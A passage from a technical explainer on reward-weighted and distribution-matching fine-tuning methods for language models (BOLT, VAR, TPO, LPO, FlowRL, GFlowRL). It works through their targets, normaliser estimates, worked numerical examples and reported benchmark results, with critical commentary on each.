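2. Sample N outputs from it for each prompt.
3. Score them with the automatic check.
4. Estimate Z for each prompt as the average of exp(r/β) over its N outputs.
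5. Store each output with the weight exp(r/β) divided by that estimate.
6. Run weighted supervised fine-tuning on the stored set for several epochs.

The last step needs neither new samples nor the reference model, so it costs about as much as ordinary fine-tuning on the same texts.

The example prompt has 16 outputs, 2 of them correct, with a reward of 1 for each correct output and 0 for the rest. The last column gives the effective sample size, calculated with the standard formula (Σw)²/Σw², which Fan also uses. This is the number of equally weighted samples whose average would be equally noisy.

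| β | Weight, correct | Weight, incorrect | Share of weight on correct outputs | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 | 0.82 | 28% | 13.1 |
| 0.5 | 4.11 | 0.56 | 51% | 6.7 |
| 0.2 | 7.64 | 0.05 | 96% | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 8.00 | 0.0004 | 100% | 2.0 |

At β = 0.1, BOLT trains almost entirely on the two correct outputs out of sixteen. Shu and colleagues prove that if correct outputs have probability p under the reference, a target that makes success nearly certain leaves an effective sample of at most about p · N, whatever the weighting scheme. The noise is less serious than the figure for one prompt suggests, because the model's parameters average over thousands of prompts. But for this prompt, the model learns almost entirely from two solutions, including any quirks they have.

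A developer can cap large weights to reduce the noise, but this changes the target. In the four-answer example at β = 0.5, capping weights at 2 lowers B's target probability from 0.67 to 0.50 and raises the others in proportion. The effective sample size grows from 51% to 71% of the samples. J falls by only 0.03, so a moderate cap can be worthwhile.

An error in the estimate of Z changes only how much a prompt counts in training. All the outputs for a prompt are divided by the same Z, so the ratios between their weights stay the same. Suppose correct outputs have a probability of 1% and one turns up among 16 samples. At β = 0.1, its true weight is about 100, but its estimated weight is 16. The estimate also divides the incorrect outputs' weights by about six, so the target for this prompt is the same, but the prompt has less influence on the model than it should.

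Mu and colleagues apply the same weights to conversations in which the model tries again after each wrong answer. Each conversation gets a single weight, so a success on the third attempt would also reinforce the two failures before it. They therefore train only on the final attempt, which they describe as an approximation to the full objective. The same problem can arise within a single output, when a correct solution contains a mistaken step that the model later fixes.

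### Outputs that are missing from the stored set

Reweighting can't add an output that the reference model never produced. If S is the set of stored outputs and the policy may use only those, Shu and colleagues show that the smallest possible shortfall is

β · log(1/π*(S))

where π*(S) is the total target probability of the stored outputs. If the set contains only A and C, π*(S) is 0.31 and the shortfall is 0.58, far more than the 0.21 for leaving the model untrained. Extra epochs fit A and C more closely and leave the loss where it is.

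The formula is exact but hard to apply to real text. In Ren and Sutherland's measurements, a typical answer had a log-probability of about −130. Sixteen such answers would cover so little of the target that the formula gives a shortfall of about 12.7 at β = 0.1, although the reward can't rise by more than 1. That figure applies to a model that can write only those sixteen exact texts. Neural networks generalise to similar outputs, and Shu and colleagues acknowledge that the loss doesn't carry over directly to an unrestricted model. The formula is more useful when all outputs with the same solution are treated as a single answer, as in the example.

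If the reference model's pass rate on a prompt is p, all N samples fail with probability (1 − p)^N. About 1/p samples give a 63% chance of at least one success, and about 3/p give 95%. A 95% chance requires a pass rate of at least 31% with 8 samples per prompt, or at least 17% with 16. When every sample fails, BOLT's weights all equal 1, so training teaches the model to imitate the wrong answers at full weight. Lowering the temperature does not change this.

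Coverage is harder still when a task has many steps and random outcomes. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, proves that the number of samples needed can grow with the cube of the effective number of steps, even when the data cover the optimum reasonably well. Data from the reference model cover the optimum less well as the temperature falls. At low temperatures, estimates that use the observed frequencies without correction can fail when many actions are rare. Discounting poorly observed actions prevents this failure.

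Sometimes all outputs in a group have the same reward because the model reaches the token limit before giving an answer. Fan trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems and found identical rewards in 99.2% of the groups. The model's long reasoning ran into a limit of 1,024 tokens, and the checker could extract an answer from only 0.6% of the outputs. After Fan switched off the long reasoning and doubled the limit, the checker could extract an answer from 85% of the outputs, the total reward rose from 3 to 181, and the share of groups with identical rewards fell to 60%.

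For prompts that the model solves rarely but not never, Shu and colleagues recommend refreshing the sampler with Iterative BOLT, which uses the trained model as the next reference, samples again and repeats the procedure. They prove that for the same total number of samples, refreshing is at least as likely to produce a useful output as drawing them all at once. At a pass rate of 5% and β = 1, sixteen samples from the starting model include a correct answer 56% of the time. Two rounds of eight include one 77% of the time, because the pass rate rises to 12.5% after the first round.

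This proof assumes that every round reaches its target exactly, including on prompts where no sample was correct. In practice, the model learns nothing about how to solve a prompt when all eight samples fail. The pass rate on that prompt can then rise only through what the model learns from other prompts, and the theorem doesn't quantify that effect. Refreshing still clearly helps on prompts with some successes, because later rounds supply more varied correct outputs.

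### The Qwen experiments

Shu and colleagues compared BOLT with other methods on Qwen3-8B, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH, a harder set. Refit trains on the same kind of reference samples as BOLT but weights them by the raw reward. VAR, discussed below, trains on weighted human-written solutions in this comparison.

| Method | GSM8K | Training time | MATH | Training time |
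|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 87.72% | | 55.80% | |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 88.40% | 2.9 h | 57.26% | 5.9 h |
| VAR | 88.64% | 6.5 h | 60.17% | 12.8 h |
| Refit | 89.23% | 7.0 h | 58.36% | 14.3 h |
| GRPO | 90.01% | 45.4 h | 61.37% | 55.7 h |
| BOLT | 90.67% | 6.8 h | 61.96% | 13.8 h |

BOLT was slightly more accurate than GRPO after a fraction of the training time. BOLT's training time appears to exclude the sampling and scoring done beforehand, so the total saving is smaller. Each result comes from a single run. BOLT's lead over GRPO is about nine of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, which is less than the sampling error of either score.

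The comparison with Refit is the most relevant to the theory. BOLT beat Refit by 1.4 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on MATH, which Shu and colleagues attribute to the different target. But the two methods also weight prompts differently. With 0/1 rewards, Refit gives a prompt with 14 correct outputs seven times the total weight of a prompt with 2, while BOLT gives both the same total. Hard prompts therefore count for more under BOLT, which might by itself explain why its lead was larger on the harder benchmark. Shu and colleagues say their runs didn't vary the exponential and the normalisation separately. They used one main temperature and didn't measure coverage or effective sample size.

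The checkpoint records show how accuracy changes as training on a fixed set continues. The table gives the best and last recorded accuracy for BOLT and iterative BOLT, but only the best for GRPO. The HumanEval row gives results on a programming test after training on a different set of coding problems.

| Model and test | Before | BOLT, best | BOLT, last | Iterative, best | Iterative, last | GRPO, best |
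|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 48.29% | 54.44% | 51.78% | 55.46% | 54.24% | 53.17% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 87.72% | 90.67% | 90.67% | 91.69% | 91.69% | 90.01% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, GSM8K | 92.03% | 95.12% | 92.04% | 96.39% | 94.37% | 93.81% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, HumanEval | 89.39% | 92.39% | 91.96% | 94.13% | 94.13% | 90.75% |

On Qwen3.5-9B, BOLT gained three points on GSM8K and then lost them all. On the smallest model, it trailed GRPO and even supervised fine-tuning at the last checkpoint where all three have scores. Its advantage on that model depends on choosing the best checkpoint by test score, and a developer would need a separate validation set to make that choice. Iterative BOLT reached higher peaks and lost less afterwards, but it also used more samples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of refreshing.

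A method can share a target with reinforcement learning and still update the model in a different direction. Fan measured a cosine of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the update directions of GRPO and reward-weighted fine-tuning, even when the samples came from a sampler anchored to the reference model. PPO and GRPO had a cosine of 1.00 under the same conditions. BOLT's weights are also specific to stored reference samples, and the next section describes an experiment in which such weights did badly on fresh samples.

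### VAR and existing datasets

Du and colleagues use the same weight, exp(r/β)/Z, in Variational Alignment with Re-weighting (VAR). VAR takes its rewards from a learned reward model and its outputs from an existing dataset, so it needs no sampling. By the matching law, it fits the dataset's distribution tilted by the reward, which equals π* only if the dataset resembles samples from the reference model.

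They trained Llama and Qwen models on OffsetBias, a preference dataset chosen for its more reliable reward scores, and tested them on Anthropic-HH. The table shows the average reward of the models' answers when training started from the pre-trained model or from a model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

| Model | DPO | VAR | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
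| Llama-3.2-1B | 45.7 | 57.4 | 63.0 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.4 | 61.5 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.5 | 62.1 | 68.0 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 68.0 | 61.8 | 67.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57.0 | 66.9 | 68.0 | 69.2 |

VAR has the clearest advantage when training starts from the pre-trained model. This is expected, because VAR includes imitation training, which DPO normally gets from an earlier stage. When training starts after supervised fine-tuning, the differences for the Llama models in the table are small. The reward model that supplied VAR's weights also graded the answers, which favours VAR.

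Judgements by GPT-4o are more independent. For Llama models that had already gone through preference training, Du and colleagues report these average win rates on the three helpfulness sets:

| Model | DPO | VAR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32% | 64% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 78% |

On the harmlessness set, DPO did better with the 3-billion-parameter model, by 76% to 63%.

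VAR scored 67.3 on Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 68.2 for GRPO, and 61.5 on Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 60.3 for GRPO. An epoch of VAR took 42 minutes on Qwen and 37 minutes on Llama, while GRPO took 2 hours 54 minutes and 3 hours 8 minutes. The Llama comparison is weak evidence, though, because the GRPO run was probably far from its best. GRPO and DPO both started from a fine-tuned Llama model, and DPO scored 69.0 on the same test.

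### Testing VAR's estimate of Z

BOLT has several outputs for each prompt and can average over them. VAR usually doesn't, so it estimates Z from a small training batch of B prompts with one output each:

Ẑ(x_i) = (1/B) · Σ exp(r(x_i, y_j)/β) · π_ref(y_j | x_i)

Here x_i is the prompt and the sum runs over all outputs y_j in the batch, most of which answer other prompts. The reward model scores each of them as if it were an answer to x_i.

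The first difficulty is the factor π_ref. Z is the average of exp(r/β) over samples from the reference model. Likely outputs already appear more often in these samples, so multiplying by π_ref counts their probability twice. In the four-answer example, the formula gives 0.85 on average, whereas Z is 2.77. Du and colleagues justify the factor by assuming that the outputs in the batch are uniformly distributed over all possible outputs. With uniform samples, the formula gives 0.69, which is Z divided by the number of possible answers. This division would be harmless if the same constant applied to every prompt, because the learning rate could absorb it, but answers from a dataset are far from a uniform sample of all possible texts.

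Using answers to other prompts causes a second problem. These answers are usually far less likely than the prompt's own answer, so the term for the prompt's own answer dominates the sum in the weight's denominator. The factor exp(r/β) then appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and mostly cancels. If the formula used whole-text probabilities, the weight would be close to B/π_ref(y_i | x_i), a huge number that hardly depends on the reward. The actual runs presumably used a rescaled probability, such as an average per token.

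Rescaling reduces the cancellation but does not remove it. Suppose the rescaled probability is 0.4 for the prompt's own answer and 0.05 for each of the seven others, which all have zero reward. At β = 1, raising the reward of the prompt's own answer from 0 to 1 should multiply its weight by 2.72, but the weight rises from 10.7 to 15.1, a factor of 1.42.

For a method with several outputs per prompt, such an error would change only how much each prompt counts. In their other main experiment, on UltraFeedback, Du and colleagues kept only the output with the highest average score for each prompt. The fitted distribution for each prompt is therefore that single output whatever its weight, so the weights can change only how much each prompt counts.

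On Qwen2.5-7B, the average over four benchmarks rose from 61.8 to 68.4 with VAR and fell to 57.4 with DPO. DPO's decline came largely from HumanEval, where it dropped from 64.6% to 33.5%, and both methods lost about twelve points on GSM8K. Changing the estimate of Z had little effect:

| Estimate of Z | Average score |
|---|---|
| Batch of 2 | 67.5 |
| Batch of 4 | 68.3 |
| Batch of 8 | 68.4 |
| Eight dedicated samples from the reference model | 68.3 |

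Du and colleagues take this as support for the estimate that needs less compute, and report that its variance falls quickly as the batch grows. But low variance doesn't show that an estimate is accurate, and the similar scores could equally mean that the weights matter little when each prompt has a single, carefully selected answer. Training on the same answers with every weight set to 1 would distinguish between these explanations, but their benchmark comparison includes only DPO and another weighted method. In Shu and colleagues' tests, VAR beat unweighted fine-tuning by 0.2 points on GSM8K and 2.9 on MATH.

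## Fitting the target with groups of fresh samples

As training changes the model, stored outputs become less representative of what it generates. Sampling a new group of outputs from the current model for each prompt keeps the samples current. A developer can then calculate the target over that group alone, replacing Z with a sum over its K outputs.

### A target for one group

*Target Policy Optimization* describes a method of the same name (TPO) that begins like GRPO. The policy generates K outputs for a prompt, and a scorer rates them. Let p_i be the policy's probability for output i, rescaled so that the group's probabilities add up to one, and let p_old,i be its value at the time of sampling. The target is

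q_i = p_old,i · exp(u_i/β) / Σ p_old,j · exp(u_j/β)

where u_i is the standardised score, calculated like GRPO's advantage. Training then minimises the cross-entropy −Σ q_i · log p_i, with q held fixed. Each log π(y_i) enters this loss through its own term, which contributes −q_i to the derivative, and through the sum that rescales the group, which contributes p_i. The derivative with respect to log π(y_i) is therefore p_i − q_i. Gradient descent lowers an output whose probability is above its target and raises one whose probability is below it.

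In this example, the group contains each of the four answers once, and the target uses the unstandardised rewards with β = 0.5. The table shows three steps of size 1 on a single softmax.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p − q at the start | +0.38 | −0.42 | 0.00 | +0.03 |
| Probability at the start | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| After one step | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| After three steps | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
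| Target | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The loss pushes A down twelve times as hard as D, although both have zero reward, because A is much more probable. Target matching therefore also lowers the probability of some outputs, but the push on A shrinks from 0.38 to 0.07 in three steps and ends when p equals q.

TPO standardises the scores and uses β = 1. The four rewards have a standard deviation of 0.41, so this is the same as using β = 0.41 on the raw rewards and gives slightly larger coefficients (+0.44 for A and −0.49 for B). On a small test task, TPO reached 1% error in 67 to 141 steps at every temperature from 0.25 to 2, and in 260 steps at a temperature of 4. A drawback of standardising is that a group in which one output scores 0.001 and the rest score 0 gets the same sharp target as a group in which one output scores 1 and the rest score 0.

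An experiment with handwritten digits shows how TPO treats a failure. The network guesses which of ten digits a picture shows and gets feedback only on whether the guess was right. After a wrong guess j, TPO changes the logits in the same direction as the plain downward push described earlier, but multiplies the push by a factor that depends on p_j, the probability of that guess. The factor is 1.37 when p_j is 0.60 and only 0.05 when p_j is 0.05, so the unlikely outputs that cause the worst squeezing get almost no push. TPO's final error was 2.9%, compared with 7.2% for a plain policy gradient using the same standardised scores.

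### How TPO performed

TPO had its largest advantage when rewards were rare. In one task, a small transformer learned from scratch to reverse a sequence of binary tokens and received a reward only if the whole sequence was correct. With eight outputs per prompt, these were the percentages of sequences with a mistake after training:

| Method | 7 tokens | 8 tokens | 9 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
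| TPO | 6.9 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| GRPO | 14.5 | 27.6 | 30.0 | 50.4 |
| GRPO without its KL penalty | 66.6 | 92.5 | over 95 | over 95 |
| PPO | 12.0 | 26.3 | 90.6 | over 95 |

PPO uses one output per prompt, so a second comparison gave it as many samples in total as the group methods. TPO still had the lowest error at every length. The paper describes no change to TPO's settings, but TPO's error at ten tokens was 19.0% in this comparison, up from 7.4% in the first. Results evidently vary considerably between sets of runs, although GRPO's 48.7% error is still much worse.

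At ten tokens, error exceeded 99% when a plain policy gradient replaced target matching with the same outputs and standardised scores, and also when the target left out p_old. Without p_old, the target gives equal probability to all outputs with equal scores, however unlikely they were before. In the example at β = 0.5, it would raise the worthless D from 0.05 to 0.08. The KL penalty in this GRPO baseline also keeps the policy close to the one that generated the samples, and GRPO did far better with the penalty than without it. Part of TPO's advantage over a plain policy gradient therefore comes from keeping the policy close to the earlier one in some way, and the rest is the difference between 50.4% error for GRPO with the penalty and 7.4% for TPO.

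That remaining difference may be partly due to how strongly each method updates on hard prompts. In a simplified task with ten possible answers per prompt, both methods move the logits in the same direction and differ only in strength. When the correct answer has a probability of 0.1, the update strength is 0.73 for TPO and 0.33 for GRPO.

The stopping point also makes it safer to reuse samples. On eight-token sequences with 32 outputs per prompt, TPO's error stayed below 2.3% whether training made 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 passes over each batch. GRPO's errors were 4.3%, 37.6%, 6.3%, 3.3% and 1.1% respectively, so it can do well here, but only with the right number of passes. TPO's gradient fell almost to zero after about 300 training steps, while GRPO's persisted even after its error had stopped improving.

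A sweep over group sizes, with four passes per batch, gave these error rates:

| Outputs per prompt | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPO | 8.9% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 2.6% | 0.36% |
| GRPO | 19.4% | 19.8% | 9.2% | 4.4% | 5.6% |

A larger group is more likely to contain a correct output, but standardising the rewards also gives it a sharper target. The target multiplies the odds of a lone success relative to a given failure by about 10 in a group of 4, and by about 3,200 in a group of 64. The sweep can't separate these two effects.

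The evidence from language models is more limited. With 16 outputs per prompt, TPO and GRPO both reached 85% to 87% on GSM8K, and Qwen3-1.7B passed 50% about ten steps earlier with TPO. On graph-colouring puzzles, the same model scored about 0.96 with TPO, while GRPO stayed near zero for 300 steps. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored about 0.96 with TPO and 0.81 with GRPO. The puzzle scores were measured on the training problems. The described set-up adds a KL penalty only for GSM8K, so GRPO was apparently run on the puzzles without the penalty that had kept it stable in the small experiments.

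### The target behind a group-based policy gradient

GRPO never calculates a target, but *Listwise Policy Optimization* proves that its first update on a new batch moves towards one. Let π_s be the policy that generated the samples, and let s_k = log(π(y_k)/π_s(y_k)) measure how far output k has moved since then. A softmax over the s_k gives a distribution P over the group. At the moment of sampling, every s_k is zero and P is uniform. The implicit target w is the softmax of the advantages A_k. For the reverse KL, KL(P ‖ w), the derivative with respect to log π(y_k) is

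P_k · (d_k − Σ P_j · d_j), where d_k = s_k − A_k

At the sampling policy, P_k is 1/K and d_k is −A_k. The sum is zero because the advantages add up to zero, so the derivative is −A_k/K. A descent step gives output k the coefficient +A_k/K, exactly as in the group-based policy gradient. As the policy moves away from π_s, the error in this match grows in proportion to the movement.

Adding a constant to every advantage leaves the softmax unchanged, so subtracting the group mean has no effect on the target. What matters is the number by which a method divides the rewards, because this number acts as the temperature. For the group of twenty answers in the example, three methods have these implicit targets:

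| Method | Divides by | Temperature | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | nothing | 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| GRPO and DAPO | standard deviation | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| MaxRL | mean reward | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

These temperatures are less informative about the methods than they appear in the table. For one prompt, the three sets of advantages are multiples of each other, so in a single step, a sharper target is indistinguishable from a larger step size. The temperature has a separate effect only if training continues towards the same target for several steps.

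Listwise Policy Optimization (LPO) does this, keeping w fixed for a batch and reducing either the forward or the reverse KL between w and P. These are the coefficients at the first step for the group of twenty at a temperature of 0.5, summed over the copies of each answer. As before, a positive number means a push down.

| Distance | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | +0.38 | −0.42 | 0.00 | +0.03 |
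| Reverse KL | +0.36 | −0.35 | −0.04 | +0.03 |

The forward version gives the same values as the TPO example. The reverse version starts like GRPO and raises C's probability because C's reward is above average, even though C's target is slightly below its starting probability. In both versions, the coefficients add up to zero, and all of them are zero when the model matches the target. Whatever the scale of the rewards, each forward-KL coefficient has an absolute value of at most 1, and the absolute values in a group add up to at most 2.

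With 0/1 rewards, even the first forward-KL step points in the same direction as GRPO's for each prompt. All correct answers in a group share one coefficient and all incorrect answers share another, and because the coefficients must sum to zero across the group, only their overall size can vary. At GRPO's temperature, the forward-KL coefficients are 1.9 times GRPO's when one answer in eight is correct and 0.76 times when half are. LPO therefore gives more weight to prompts with rare successes, as TPO does.

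LPO starts with a uniform distribution P over the group, while TPO starts with the outputs' own probabilities, which can differ enormously for long texts. Suppose a group has two outputs with log-probabilities of −100 and −120, and only the less likely one is correct. TPO, as the paper defines it, gives the correct output a starting probability of about 2 in a billion and a target of 15 in a billion, so p − q is practically zero and the model learns almost nothing. LPO gives it a starting probability of 0.50 and, at GRPO's temperature, a target of 0.88. This problem hardly arises in TPO's small tasks, whose outputs had at most ten tokens. The language models trained with TPO did learn, so either their outputs' log-probabilities were closer together or the code rescaled them.

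With two outputs, LPO resembles DPO with soft labels. At a temperature of 1, its target gives a correct output a 73% probability of being preferred to an incorrect one, and its update vanishes when the gap between their log-ratios reaches 1. DPO has no such finite stopping point when each pair has a single label. But LPO's loss depends only on how the sampled outputs compare with one another. If the log-probabilities of all the outputs in a group fall by the same amount, P stays the same, and so does TPO's p. A group target therefore doesn't rule out likelihood displacement in a model with shared parameters.

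The stopping point also applies to only one batch. The next group is sampled from the updated policy, and its target is set relative to that policy. The reward weighting therefore compounds, as in iterative BOLT, and the policy moves towards pure reward maximisation. LPO's experiments used no penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model, so nothing in the objective stopped this.

### LPO's results and the need for negative coefficients

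*Listwise Policy Optimization* compares the explicit and implicit versions in 15 settings, which combine the three temperatures above with five pairs of model and task. The pairs cover a number puzzle, mathematics with two sizes of model, programming, and geometry with images. The paper compares the versions on average accuracy and pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

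| Comparison | Average accuracy | pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL better than the policy gradient | 13 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Reverse KL better than the policy gradient | 13 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

Forward KL also beat reverse KL on pass@k in 13 of 15 settings. This agrees with the theory, since forward KL heavily penalises giving almost no probability to an answer that the target contains. In a separate test on the number puzzle, with groups of 2 to 32 outputs, reverse KL gave better average accuracy, while forward KL gave better results when the model had 64 attempts.

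These counts come from training curves and don't show how large the differences were. The settings also share tasks and models, so they are fewer than 15 independent tests. Both versions of LPO generally kept entropy higher than the policy gradients did and had smaller, steadier gradients. It is less clear whether the self-correcting coefficients caused this, because LPO averages an output's log-probability over its tokens, and this average probably moves little during the few updates on one batch. P would then stay close to uniform, and the coefficients would hardly change before the next batch.

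A further test on MATH with Qwen3-1.7B-Base used the same target but removed the comparison within the group. Its loss, −Σ w_k · log π(y_k), raises the probability of every sampled output in proportion to its target weight and has no term that lowers any of them. Accuracy was far lower than with either LPO or GRPO.

BOLT and VAR use purely positive weights of this kind successfully on stored outputs, but on fresh samples these weights fail because they add noise to the update. Subtracting a constant from every weight doesn't change the average update on fresh samples, so subtracting 1/K, which gives LPO's first step, only removes noise. The noise is easiest to see when all outputs in a group have the same reward. LPO's coefficients are then zero, while the positive weights still raise the probability of all K samples, so the model moves towards whatever it happened to generate. With stored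 outputs from a frozen reference, the same pull is useful because it holds the policy near the reference.

### FlowRL and its learned normaliser

TPO and LPO avoid Z by working only within a group. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, instead trained a second network to predict it. Their method adapts a loss from generative flow networks, models that learn to produce objects such as molecules with probabilities proportional to their rewards. At the target distribution, log Z + log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) equals r(y)/β for every output, so training minimises the squared difference:

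L = (log Z_φ + log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β)²

Z_φ is the output of a small three-layer network that reads the model's internal representation of the prompt. It learns together with the policy.

The loss pushes each output's log-probability up or down in proportion to the difference inside the brackets. In the example at β = 0.5, log Z is 1.02, and the difference starts at +1.02 for A and D, −0.98 for B and +0.02 for C. The loss therefore pushes A and D down and B up, and the pushes shrink as the policy approaches the target.

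Zhu and colleagues prove that, averaged over fresh samples, this gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the reverse KL to the target. By the identity from the first section, the average update therefore also follows the gradient of ordinary expected reward with a KL penalty, although they present FlowRL as a move from reward maximisation to distribution matching. In practice, the two methods differ in how strongly they tie the model to the reference model, how noisy their updates are, and what happens when training reuses samples.

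FlowRL makes two changes for long reasoning texts. It divides the log-ratio by the number of tokens, because otherwise the gradients of outputs with thousands of tokens become too large. It also weights each output by how much its probability has changed since sampling, keeping the weight within set limits. Removing these weights reduced Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 35.6% to 26.7%.

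With the weights, FlowRL beat GRPO by 3 points on the 7-billion-parameter model and by 10 points on the 32-billion-parameter one. The larger model's gains came mainly from three of the six benchmarks, and PPO did better than FlowRL on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. In programming, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with FlowRL reached a Codeforces rating of 1549, compared with 1403 for PPO and 1314 for GRPO.

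### Replacing the normaliser with a batch estimate

The learned normaliser contributed little to these gains. In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced log Z_φ with random numbers (mean 0.5, standard deviation 1). The 7-billion-parameter model then averaged 36.2% accuracy, slightly above the 35.6% it reached with FlowRL. They argue that the few hundred steps of a typical run are too few to train the normaliser network from scratch, whereas the policy starts from an already capable model.

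Random numbers also do so little harm for a simpler reason. An error in log Z adds the same amount to the bracket of every output for a prompt, which doesn't change the average update over fresh samples. The error does add noise, and a badly wrong normaliser can add a lot. In the public log of a FlowRL run, Liu and colleagues found gradient norms above one million in 55 of 421 steps, while the norms for GRPO and their own method never exceeded 6.2.

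Their method, GFlowRL, estimates log Z from the group itself by averaging

r(y)/β − log(π_s(y)/π_ref(y))

over the G sampled outputs. This needs no extra network. They prove that if training brings the loss to zero with the policy and the sampler equal, the policy is π* and the estimate is exactly log Z. The proof leaves out length normalisation and doesn't show that training will reach this point.

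When π_s differs from the target π*, the estimate is too low by KL(π_s ‖ π*) on average. At the start of the example, the estimate is 0.60 instead of 1.02. The brackets are then +0.60 for A and D, −1.40 for B and −0.40 for C. These are the GRPO advantages multiplied by −0.86, so when training starts from the reference model, GFlowRL's first step is an ordinary group-based policy gradient step. The two methods differ later, as the log-ratio term grows and pulls the policy back towards the reference.

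GFlowRL also evaluates the bracket at the sampling policy and clips it to between −ε_low and +ε_high, where ε_high is the larger limit. Liu and colleagues say that this leaves more room for raising the probability of correct answers than for lowering that of others. But in the loss as written, a positive bracket lowers an output's probability, so the larger limit leaves more room for lowering probabilities. Unless the code uses the opposite sign, the clipping does the reverse of what they intend.

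These are average accuracies on the six mathematics benchmarks. The two Qwen3 models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.0% | 22.7% | 74.5% | 81.3% |
| PPO | 32.0% | 43.3% | | |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 38.3% | 75.8% | 82.4% |
| FlowRL | 35.6% | 48.4% | did not converge | did not converge |
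| GFlowRL | 40.9% | | 78.3% | 83.4% |

On the largest model, GFlowRL trained for 30 steps and GRPO for 100. In programming, a 14-billion-parameter model reached a Codeforces rating of 2048 with GFlowRL, 144 points higher than with FlowRL. The strongest case for dropping the learned normaliser is that it made training possible on the two models where FlowRL failed. GFlowRL's lead on the 7-billion-parameter model comes more from clipping. Without clipping, GFlowRL averaged 37.0%, only 1.4 points above FlowRL.

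Dividing by length also changes the target. If every output has L tokens, the policy that brings the loss to zero is the target for a temperature of β/L instead of β. Liu and colleagues set 1/β to 8, so with outputs of 1,000 tokens, each unit of reward adds 8,000 to the exponent. With 0/1 rewards, this target is practically the reference model restricted to correct outputs. This may help explain why accuracy varied only between 36.4% and 38.2% when they changed 1/β from 1 to 15, since all these targets are almost equally sharp.

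When lengths differ, the target also favours longer correct outputs. Suppose a quarter of the reference model's outputs are correct and nearly all are about 1,000 tokens long. A correct 1,000-token output is then 4 times as probable under the target as under the reference model, one with 1,200 tokens about 5 times, and one with 2,000 tokens about 16 times. Liu and colleagues consider the distortion mild because lengths vary only modestly within a group, and these figures support that view as long as the variation is in fact modest.

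A target of this kind removes wrong answers but keeps the reference model's variety of correct ones. The diversity scores from a judge model are consistent with this. On a scale from 1 to 5, PPO scored 1.15, GRPO 1.21, FlowRL 2.64 and GFlowRL 3.93. The gap is much larger than the variation between repeated judgements, although all the scores depend on how one model rates diversity.

### How a moving target loses diversity

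FlowRL and GFlowRL tie their targets to a frozen reference, while TPO and LPO recalculate theirs from the latest policy. In theory, recalculating the target need not reduce variety among equally good answers, because an exact update preserves the probability ratios between outputs with the same reward, such as A and D. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that sampling noise undermines this in practice.

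Huang and colleagues begin with a case that has no useful signal. A model trains on its own outputs, each with a reward of 1. On average the parameters don't move, because the average of ∇ log π(y) is zero, but any single batch moves them a little in a random direction. The next batch comes from the changed model, so nothing reverses the movement. They call this variance accumulation, and prove that such steps lower the expected entropy if entropy is a concave function of the parameters along every possible step, meaning that its graph curves downwards.

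The result also holds when every sample gets a reward of −1. This doesn't spread probability out, even though likely outputs come up most often and so receive most of the downward pushes. The example with four answers shows why. The starting entropy is 1.03, and the model generates one answer, which receives one downward push of size 1.

| Answer pushed down | Chance | Entropy afterwards | Change |
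|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1.15 | +0.12 |
| B | 25% | 0.72 | −0.31 |
| C | 10% | 0.78 | −0.26 |
| D | 5% | 0.81 | −0.22 |
| Average | | 0.99 | −0.04 |

Pushing down A, the most common outcome, raises entropy, but pushing down any of the less likely answers moves so much probability to A that entropy falls on average. This is the squeezing effect again, with samples from the model itself. Huang and colleagues saw the rare but pronounced drops in entropy that this implies in their experiment with penalties. Rewarding every sample instead lowers average entropy by 0.08.

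The theorem requires entropy to be concave. With two answers and free logits, this holds only while the likelier answer has a probability below about 82%. Above that, small random steps raise expected entropy. The theorem therefore explains the initial narrowing of a varied distribution better than it explains a complete collapse.

In reinforcement learning, noise acts alongside a real reward signal. Huang and colleagues found that subtracting a baseline to reduce noise made entropy fall less, while the final training reward was similar. This result is consistent with the failure of purely positive weights in the LPO experiment, since those weights leave the same noise in place.

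But entropy can fall without a loss of useful variety. For 0/1 rewards, total entropy is approximately the entropy among correct outputs times the accuracy, plus the entropy among incorrect outputs times the error rate. Huang and colleagues measured several times as much entropy among incorrect outputs as among correct ones, so total entropy falls as accuracy improves, even if the correct outputs stay just as varied.

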